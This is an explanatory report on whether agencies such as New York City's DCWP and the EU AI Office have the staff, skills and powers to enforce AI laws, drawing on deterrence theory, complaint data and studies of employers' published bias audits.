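# Whether agencies given new AI enforcement duties have the capacity to carry them out

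## What an agency needs in order to enforce an AI law

Since 2021 New York City, several US states and the European Union have passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and assigned public agencies to enforce them. Some of these agencies are new, such as the European Commission's AI Office. Others are decades old and already had many other duties. New York City's law on AI in hiring, for example, is enforced by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also polices pricing, subscription terms and the treatment of workers. Whether such agencies can do the new work depends on their enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, technical skill, legal powers and information they need to find violations, prove them and have them corrected.

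Capacity matters because obeying an AI law takes money or time. An employer has to pay for a yearly audit, and an AI company has to spend time assessing the risks of its models. Firms have less reason to do these things if nobody is likely to notice when they don't. Plenty of firms obey anyway, out of habit or for fear of bad publicity or a private lawsuit, so *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) is a little too strong when it says of the EU's law that "Regulation is nothing without enforcement". The claim holds much better for firms that would rather not comply, and those are the ones an enforcer has to reach.

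### Local Law 144

New York City's hiring law is a good first example because its duties are simple. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). These are processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, race and ethnicity. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess.

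In its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explained that this law does not require them to take any specific action on audit results, even bad ones, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. DCWP sends discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

DCWP has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using a tool without an audit could cost a company up to $44,000 over 30 days and up to $546,500 over 365 days. To collect sums like that, the city would have to prove that the tool was used on each of those days.

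### The steps of enforcement

An enforcer first has to know which companies the law covers. This is difficult under Local Law 144 because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the software, which outsiders cannot see. In slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) said the law covers a tool if it is the only factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules a human choice. So the law covers résumé-scoring software at a company that weights it above its human reviewers, but not at one that weights it slightly below them. Employers do not have to register their tools, and according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), they have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. In principle DCWP can dispute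 an employer's reading, but only once it has learned how that employer hires. The AI Office can more easily identify who is covered by the rules for the most capable AI models, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one.

The agency then needs leads, which come from complaints, whistleblowers, news reports or its own searches. DCWP asks complainants for details of the job posting, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. This is hard for a rejected applicant to provide, especially if the employer never mentioned a tool. The European Commission runs separate channels for the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. Companies using the last of these must identify themselves and give reasons, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for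 downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Receiving complaints takes few resources, but sorting the strong from the weak requires staff who know the law.

An agency needs technical skill to examine the evidence. Confirming that an audit summary is on a website takes a few minutes, but checking its numbers requires the underlying hiring data and someone able to redo the calculation. It also requires a standard to check against, and Local Law 144 provides little guidance on one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP also does not approve auditors.

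The shortage of skilled staff is worse for the most advanced AI systems, because agencies compete for specialists with the companies they supervise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about the EU, noting that governments struggle to recruit technical staff in general and that AI is among the hardest fields in which to compete. Software may save some labour, but officials must be able to use what it produces. Flagging a suspicious web page, for example, does not establish that it breaks the law. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) compares regulators' needs with academic tools that detect deceptive designs on websites, and examines whether the data these tools gather is useful for enforcement.

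Skilled staff also need access to the companies and AI systems they investigate. DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas. The AI Office has broader powers over the AI systems it supervises. Under *Article 75a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, bring in outside experts and order a company to explain its system.

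Deciding a case takes lawyers and time. Penalties under Local Law 144 go before an administrative tribunal, so DCWP's evidence has to hold up there. Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions in the Court of Justice of the European Union. Novelli and colleagues expected wealthy developers to delay the stricter rules by using such challenges to dispute whether their models belong in the strictest category. Declining to act also takes staff time, because when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement, the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

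An agency's ability to impose a remedy depends mostly on its legal powers. New York City's lawyers can ask a court to order an employer to comply, on top of any fine. The AI Office can demand that a model's developer reduce a risk, restrict the model or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's answers to companies. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office may also recover the full cost of its enforcement work from a company that broke the rules, but it has to pay its investigators in the meantime.

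Last, the agency has to check that the company did what it was told. A bias audit is valid for only a year, so an employer that complied last spring may be in breach this spring, and a developer may have replaced its model several times in between. These checks are easy to skip because they take staff time away from new cases.

### Waiting for complaints and going to look

In complaint-driven enforcement, an agency opens a case mainly when someone outside it reports a violation. In proactive enforcement, the agency looks for violations itself through inspections, sweeps (checks of many companies at once) or requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers). Complaint-driven enforcement costs less and shows the agency where people feel wronged, but the agency learns only what outsiders can see. Proactive enforcement costs more at the start because the agency needs a list of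 targets, staff with time to follow a hunch, and the power to demand documents from companies that nobody has accused of anything.

Most AI enforcers, including the AI Office, may investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. National authorities in the EU can monitor companies remotely and obtain documentation, data sets and source code, yet the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as "an essential contribution" to enforcement. With the developers of the most advanced models, the AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. The dialogues are proactive because they can start without a complaint. How much the Office learns from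 them depends on how frank the companies are and how well its staff can check the answers.

An agency's enforcement practices can also change. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert that the law firm WilmerHale published in November, describes a DCWP with a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for data-driven investigations. The firm defends companies against such agencies, so it has some reason to make DCWP sound formidable. The alert's list of the department's priorities also gives at least as much space to prices and subscriptions as to hiring tools, so additional investigators will not necessarily work on Local Law 144.

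### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more than hiring, and it splits enforcement between Brussels and the 27 member states. Marcelin (2026) calls this split a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Amendments adopted in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved more of the work to the AI Office. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products put to some use, and for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers of the most capable GPAI models, called models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties.

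| Enforcer | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | All GPAI models; AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model; AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines |
| National market surveillance authorities | Other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems that EU institutions use |

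The middle row includes some systems that the AI Office in Brussels would otherwise supervise. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, leaves national authorities in charge of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and of systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, even where one company made both the model and the system. The two levels also depend on each other for information. If the developer of the underlying model withholds information that a national authority needs to finish investigating a high-risk system, the authority can ask the AI Office to get it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

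Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI, the transparency duties and the bans on certain practices began on 2 August 2026. The heaviest part of national agencies' work will come later, when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

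Unlike Local Law 144, the AI Act sets a standard for enforcement capacity. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires member states to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". Each authority must have enough permanent staff who together understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks and the relevant law. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years. However, the article does not quantify "adequate", and each government assesses its own authorities.

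Member states may also choose what kind of agency enforces the Act, and Novelli and colleagues compared the options. A new agency can hire for the task, but it takes a long time to set up and may know little about the industries it supervises. An existing agency knows the industries but may interpret the Act too narrowly. For Germany, they preferred a team of AI specialists inside an established regulator, though they conceded that the technical posts would be hard to fill.

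### State laws and frontier AI laws

American states have mostly assigned enforcement of their AI laws to existing offices. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, then postponed its start. Colorado and Texas rely on their attorneys general, who also enforce many other statutes. Illinois wrote its rule on AI in employment into its Human Rights Act, so complaints go to the state's civil rights agency. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes enacted American AI legislation as limited in number and reach, although lawmakers have introduced many bills.

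Frontier AI laws cover the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only a handful of companies fall under these laws, so the enforcer can easily identify them. Evaluating the evidence is harder, because judging whether a developer followed its own safety plan may require knowledge that few people outside these companies have.

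### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody publishes a measure of enforcement capacity, so the evidence is indirect. The easiest evidence to collect is the text of the law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on, among other things, whether they name an oversight body, give it real powers and set aside money and expertise for it. These grades measure what lawmakers promised. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, concludes that formal powers do not by themselves indicate capacity. It also warns that visible enforcement may cluster in places with better administration and reporting, which makes it hard to compare agencies by counting published cases. An agency with few cases may have few investigators, but it may also have received few complaints or had few violations to pursue.

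Studies of compliance look at the companies instead. Researchers can count how many employers have posted a bias audit, but an employer that hasn't posted one may have broken the law or may not use a covered tool, a problem known as null compliance. Auditors with access to an agency's files can learn more. New York's state comptroller audited DCWP and called its enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Such an audit is the most direct evidence available, but it covers one agency over one period, and DCWP has since gained staff and a new commissioner.

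Budgets and fiscal notes, a legislature's official estimates of what a bill will cost, show how many people lawmakers thought the job would take, but not whether anyone filled the posts. Headcounts are better evidence of staffing, but the total can be misleading. Of the AI Office's 145 staff in July 2026, only about half worked in its compliance and safety teams, based on figures in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A first case shows that an agency can bring one, but is not evidence about the violations it missed. Theory can predict how a short-staffed agency will behave if its assumptions fit that agency. Older regulators, such as those for privacy, have records long enough to show what happened after the first few years, but most of the companies they supervised were not building AI models.

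## What theory predicts when staff are few and cases start with complaints

Economists usually explain why firms obey rules with a cost comparison that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker set aside special theories of the criminal mind and treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. The essay covers regulation as well as violent crime, and its opening examples of restricted activities include discrimination against minorities. Applied to a firm, the model says that the firm complies when:

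cost of complying < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Becker treats both the probability of punishment and its size as public choices, since spending on police and courts helps determine the probability and the law sets the size. If an agency has few staff, the probability is low, and only a large fine can make up for it.

The economist David Weil applied this reasoning to the Wage and Hour Division, the US agency that enforces the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. Weil later led the agency. In *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* (2010), Weil explained that if an employer gains $1,000 by underpaying its workers, the penalty has to be $2,000 when the chance of an investigation is 50%, $4,000 when it is 25% and $10,000 when it is 10%. Weil put the yearly chance of an investigation at 0.8% for restaurants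 of the largest fast-food brands. By the same arithmetic, the penalty would have to be $125,000.

### A worked example for Local Law 144

Nobody knows a violator's chance of a penalty under Local Law 144, so the following numbers are illustrative. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool every day for a year without a bias audit faces at most $546,500 in penalties under the *Penalties* section of New York City's code. If one such violator in 1,000 pays that sum each year, the expected penalty is about $547. An employer that cares only about money will therefore skip an audit that costs $10,000. The chance of a penalty would have to exceed about 1.8%, or one in 55, for the audit to be cheaper.

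Published audit prices vary a lot. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) lists $1,950 for a single tool, the price at Langley's own auditing firm. *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, published by SHRM, the trade association for human resources managers, gives a range of $20,000 to $75,000. That range comes from Pandologic, a software vendor that had paid for an audit of its own products.

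The size of the fine is less certain than it appears from the statute. New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. Unless the law specifies otherwise, a second violation is one that follows an earlier finding or settlement within two years. Read literally, this would make every day in an employer's first case a first violation, so a year would cost 365 × $375, or $136,875. The statute's wording fits the higher total better, but a defence lawyer would surely argue for the lower one.

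| Price of the audit | Chance of a penalty needed if a year costs $546,500 | Chance needed if a year costs $136,875 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| $10,000 | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| $20,000 | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| $75,000 | 13.7% | 54.8% |

Most of these thresholds are low compared with those in American labour law. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, did the same calculation for federal wage rules and found that a typical firm would need to expect a 78–88% chance of detection for compliance to make financial sense. This is because most employers caught underpaying workers pay little more than the wages they owed. In some industries with many violations, the yearly chance of an inspection may be as low as 2%. New York City's daily fines are much larger relative to the cost of obeying, so in theory Local Law 144's weak point is the probability of a penalty.

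Complying costs more than the price of the audit, though, because an employer must also publish the results, which a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use in a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, argues that this gives them a strong incentive not to find out what an audit would show, since such cases can cost much more than the city's fines. If an employer thinks publication adds a 1% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, its expected costs rise by $10,000, and the threshold for a $10,000 audit doubles to 3.7%.

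Firms act on how likely they think they are to be investigated, which may be far from the true probability. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face more frequent investigations and higher penalties, and a warning like that can push some of them to comply before DCWP opens any new cases. Similarly, Weil found that restaurant and hotel employers responded to investigations of other businesses in their zip code. A small agency therefore gets more compliance from a case that it publicises.

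Many firms do not calculate the expected penalty, and some break rules by accident. Stansbury accepts this but argues that the line between accidental and deliberate violations is blurred, because a firm that expects a larger penalty has more reason to learn the rules. Stansbury also cites two studies in which employers in states with higher penalties were less likely to pay below the minimum wage. The argument applies well to Local Law 144, because employers have to work out for themselves whether their software counts as an automated employment decision tool.

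### Why complaints miss violations

If an agency opens cases only after complaints, a violator's chance of a penalty cannot be higher than the chance that somebody complains. To complain under Local Law 144, a rejected applicant has to learn that software scored the application, know that a city law covers such software, find out that DCWP is the office to contact, and believe that a complaint will achieve something. Even if the complaint leads to a fine, the money goes to the city and the applicant still does not have the job.

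Employers have some control over whether applicants complain, because applicants mostly learn about the tool from the employer's own notice. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is less likely to face a complaint than one that skips only the audit. A missing notice is a separate violation, but that matters only once DCWP has a case. Even applicants who know about the tool cannot tell whether the law covers it. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, reported that its researchers knew of no complaints to DCWP at that time.

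Wage law provides much better data on complaints. It should also be an easier case, since workers can see what they are paid, yet few go to the government. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers about violations and how they responded. They found that 38% had experienced violations. Of those, only 26.5% complained, mostly to their managers, and 1.4% reported the problem to a state or federal agency, or about five of every 1,000 workers surveyed.

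An older survey, the National Employment Law Project's *How Do Workers Make Complaints About Working Conditions?* (2010), supports the same conclusion. In 2008 interviews with 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, 95.5% of those who had complained had done so orally to a supervisor or employer.

Weil and colleagues cite workers' fear of retaliation as one reason for the gap between violations and complaints. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) reports that more than 22% of American workers would not report unsafe conditions because of this fear. In an earlier essay, Weil also described complaining as a public goods problem, because all the workers a complaint helps share its benefits while the person who complains bears the risk alone. Rejected job applicants have less to fear from the employer, but they also have much less information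 than its employees do.

A low number of complaints would matter less if workers complained more often in industries with more violations, because an agency could then use complaints to decide where to send its investigators. David Weil and Amanda Pyles tested this for American workplaces by comparing how often workers in each industry complained with estimates of how often employers there broke the overtime rules. According to Weil's later summary, their 2005 and 2006 studies found no correlation between the two. A 2007 follow-up estimated that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, though the ratio varied greatly between industries.

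*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers workplace safety law as well as wage law, states the result a little more cautiously, finding that actual compliance explained a relatively small share of the differences in complaint rates. On either finding, an agency that follows complaints will spend much of its time in the wrong industries. In 2008, about three quarters of the Wage and Hour Division's investigations began with a complaint.

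These figures cover wages, and nobody has made an equivalent estimate for hiring software. The ratio there is probably worse, because an underpaid worker at least has a payslip to check, while a rejected applicant may have no similar record.

### What complaints are good for

Complaints are cheap and bring in local knowledge that an inspector would need days to gather, such as which manager edits the timesheets. According to Weil, most complaints to the Wage and Hour Division concern real problems. Complaints work best when the victim can see the harm and knows who caused it, as with an unpaid final wage or a subscription that a company refuses to cancel.

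A large number of applicants can also make a complaint more likely. If one applicant in 1,000 would complain about an unlawful tool, an employer with 5,000 applicants should expect five complaints, and DCWP needs only one to open a case. But applicants can complain only if they know about the tool, and an employer that posts no notice hides it from all 5,000.

Organisations can make complaints more likely. In the survey by Weil and colleagues, unionised workers were about eight times as likely as non-unionised workers to complain to the government. A civil rights group that tested hiring websites and filed complaints for applicants could play a similar part under an AI law, though it would be doing some of the agency's work of finding violations.

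Agencies can also prioritize complaints by industry. Weil proposed sorting industries by their complaint rates and by estimates of their violation rates that do not rely on complaints. The division would then investigate more broadly when a complaint came from an industry with many violations but few complaints, and spend less on complaints from industries with few violations. Government surveys provide such estimates for wages, but no comparable survey covers automated hiring tools.

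If a small staff has no way to sort complaints, they can take up all its time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Wage and Hour Division lost 25% of its investigators between 2010 and 2019. The division kept up its caseload partly by not investigating low-priority complaints.

### Persuasion first, with a threat behind it

Responsive regulation is a theory of how an agency can get compliance without punishing everyone who breaks a rule. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. They pictured an agency's options as a pyramid, with conversation, advice and warnings at the base, and fines and then the harshest penalties towards the top. As *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* summarises the method, inspectors always start at the bottom and move up only if persuasion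 fails.

Trying persuasion before opening a formal case can save a lot of staff time. An agency with four investigators might have 800 working days a year and 100 firms that appear to be breaking a rule. Suppose persuading a firm takes one day and a formal case takes 60. If 90 firms comply after the first contact, the agency uses 100 days on persuasion and 600 on formal cases against the other ten, so it can deal with all 100 firms within the year. Formal cases against all of them would take 6,000 days.

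If only 50 firms comply, the remaining 50 would need 3,000 days of work, but the agency has 700 left, enough for 11 cases. The other 39 firms escape enforcement, and other firms may notice and ignore the next letter. A small agency can therefore look effective for years while firms believe its threat, then lose control quickly once they stop. Braithwaite made the same point in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, writing that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks". The agency also needs a range of smaller sanctions, since firms may not believe that it will use its harshest penalty for a minor offence.

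An enforcer that can punish only a few violators can deter more of them by announcing whom it will punish first. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob, and an enforcer who can punish only one of them per round. Each will risk breaking the rule if the other also breaks it, so both do. If the enforcer announces that Al will be punished when both break the rule, Al is certain to be punished for breaking it, so he complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone. An AI regulator could similarly publish its priorities, for example the largest employers first.

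This trick depends on the enforcer seeing who broke the rule. So does the pyramid, because an agency cannot persuade a firm whose violation it has not noticed. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points to extensive research on how inspectors negotiate once they are on site, but for New York City's hiring law, the main difficulty comes earlier, in detecting violations.

### When there are only a few companies to watch

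The most capable AI models come from a small number of developers, and this changes the problem. It helps to split the probability of a penalty into two parts:

probability of a penalty = chance that the agency examines the firm × chance that it then recognises and proves the violation

When a law covers thousands of employers, each has a tiny chance of being examined, and raising that chance takes a lot of work. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that their team of six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 116 bias audits under Local Law 144, all of which had already been published. The AI Office doesn't have to search, because developers must report their most capable models to the Commission. It also has many more staff than there are such developers, so it could examine every one of them each year.

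Repeated contact also suits responsive regulation, because an agency that deals with the same few companies every year can treat each one according to whether it kept its past promises. But a typical small employer may never meet an inspector. Weil quotes British figures of around 5,000 minimum wage visits a year among 1.6 million employers, or an average of one visit per employer every 320 years.

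The harder part is then recognising and proving a violation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* raises questions about access and evidence that are just as difficult when the regulator knows which company to ask. A developer's safety report may run to hundreds of pages. To decide whether its risk assessment was adequate, officials may have to repeat some of the tests or notice that an important one is missing. Complaints are unlikely to reveal such omissions, because the people who know about them are mostly the developer's employees, who have the same reasons as other workers to keep quiet.

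Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. The AI Office examines the developer every year but has only a 1 in 20 chance of recognising and proving a given violation. The expected penalty is therefore €30 million. That is enough to make the developer spend €10 million on safety testing, but not enough to make it delay a release if the delay would cost €100 million. If better staff raised the chance to 1 in 4, the expected penalty would be €150 million, and delaying the release would be cheaper than risking the fine.

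Even if detection were certain, a delay that cost more than €600 million would not be worth it to the company. A fine alone would not be enough to deter it, and the AI Office would have to use its power to restrict or recall the model. Its staff would need to understand the model well enough to defend that decision in court.

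## How many employers published the bias audits New York City requires

Employers post their Local Law 144 audits on their own websites. They do not have to send DCWP a copy, and the city keeps no public list. Finding out how many employers have complied requires searching company websites one at a time. Several groups have done this since 2023, and all found very few audits.

### The search of 391 employers

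The most systematic search ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and the consumer group Consumer Reports trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, and published the results in *Null Compliance*.

The team started with employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. They then removed businesses far from New York, which left 511, and picked 391 at random. Most of these employers recruit graduates for professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

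Including the pilot employers probably raised the count. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were still on the list of 511, a random draw would have put about 11 of them in the sample, and the team found only 18 employers in the sample that had posted audits. The rate among the other employers may have been closer to 2% than to the 5% the team reported.

Each student had an hour of training, then up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers checked it. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be bias audits were. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask for corrections, which produced two more audits.

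| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and they often ran out of time. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study for the public, describes audits in website footers, FAQ pages, dropdown menus and downloadable PDFs. The audits were mostly tables of figures. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some used the same one as their software vendor, and none included enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also had nothing to compare the figures with, because no law requires employers to report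 how biased their human recruiters are.

The law was meant to help applicants use this information to avoid biased employers, which would push employers towards fairer software. Consumer Reports concluded that such laws create work for consumers, who probably won't do it if it is hard.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

The team found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers but declined to call them violators. A missing audit does not by itself show that an employer broke the law, a problem called null compliance. The team listed seven possible explanations for a missing one, and the right-hand column below shows how the text of the law applies to each.

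| Why there may be nothing to find | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law covers its tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
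| It has an audit and has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules call for a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Most of the trouble comes from employers deciding for themselves that the law does not cover their tool. Coverage depends on how much weight they give the tool's output. Consumer Reports gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language. The company needs no audit if it treats the result as one of several equally important factors. If the hiring manager in practice gives the most weight to the AI's result, it is hard to see how anyone outside the company would find out.

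Of the 26 employers that answered the team's survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some documents the students found also suggest confusion about the law's scope. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Others stated that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

Lawyers disagree about the boundary too. The legal journalist Fleischer-Black interviewed several of them in 2023 for *NYC AI Audit Law*. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to a tool that sorts through hundreds of résumés and leaves 30 for a human to read. Arguably the tool alone decided to reject everyone else, which would bring it within the law. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that recruiters often will not read all of the lowest-ranked applications. If Halm's reading is right, many employers who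 consider themselves exempt are covered, but someone would have to establish that in a case.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked the city to keep it, and the city did. DCWP's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gave the July 2023 version three years later.

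DCWP also runs into null compliance. The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no proactive investigatory powers. That is true of Local Law 144 itself, but the commissioner, unlike the students, has a general power to issue subpoenas, and WilmerHale notes that the department may also begin with a simple request for information. DCWP could have written to the 253 employers that had jobs open in the city and no visible audit, and asked each one how it uses hiring software. The letters would have cost little to send, and most of the work would have been in testing the answers.

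### What the published audits show

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the formula is:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a screening tool passes 100 of 200 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

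If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide disparities when an employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 10%.

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had made public between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, refining their search terms as they learned what audits usually look like. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had published one.

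Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team made permanent copies. One report disappeared before the team could verify its figures and had to be left out. The audits were published in formats ranging from PDFs to slides to web pages, and the team had to enter some of the numbers by hand. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it. In 62% of the audits, the team could not tell which job the tool was for.

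The calculations were also inconsistent. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1 because the most-selected group is always the denominator. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. Most reports used real hiring data, but 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. Some of these auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats people.

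Even real data may come from other companies, because employers are allowed to pool it. NBC Universal's audit covered 4.1 million applications to several employers that used the same software, Fleischer-Black reported, and none of its ratios was below 0.82. The insurer The Hartford audited two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and got ratios as low as 0.33 for groups of fewer than ten people. Its auditor warned that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless". An official comparing the two audits would learn little about which company treats applicants more fairly.

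Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The Cornell team had reported that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but that is a share of ratios rather than of audits. The Cornell reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have appeared in as many as nine of the 13 reports. Gerchick and colleagues also had an additional year of audits.

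Missing data may be a bigger problem than any of this, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, another 20 applicants might not have stated their race. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the impact ratio would be 0.70. If the tool passed all 20, the ratio would be 1.03. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.03 when the published figure is 0.84.

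Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. That value assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the team assumed they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than with complete information, so their published ratios mean very little.

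An official who only checked that each employer had posted an audit would miss all of this. Finding a ratio above 1 requires careful reading, and finding out how an auditor handled missing data requires statistical training and access to the original records.

### Why auditors thought the system was failing

Groves and colleagues studied how the law worked for the people carrying it out. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but agreed that it did not work well. The researchers concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

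One reason was that the law relies on publicity and lets employers keep using a biased tool. Another was the definition of a covered tool, which several auditors saw as a loophole. Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Some auditors first had to deal with clients who asked whether an audit was worth paying for.

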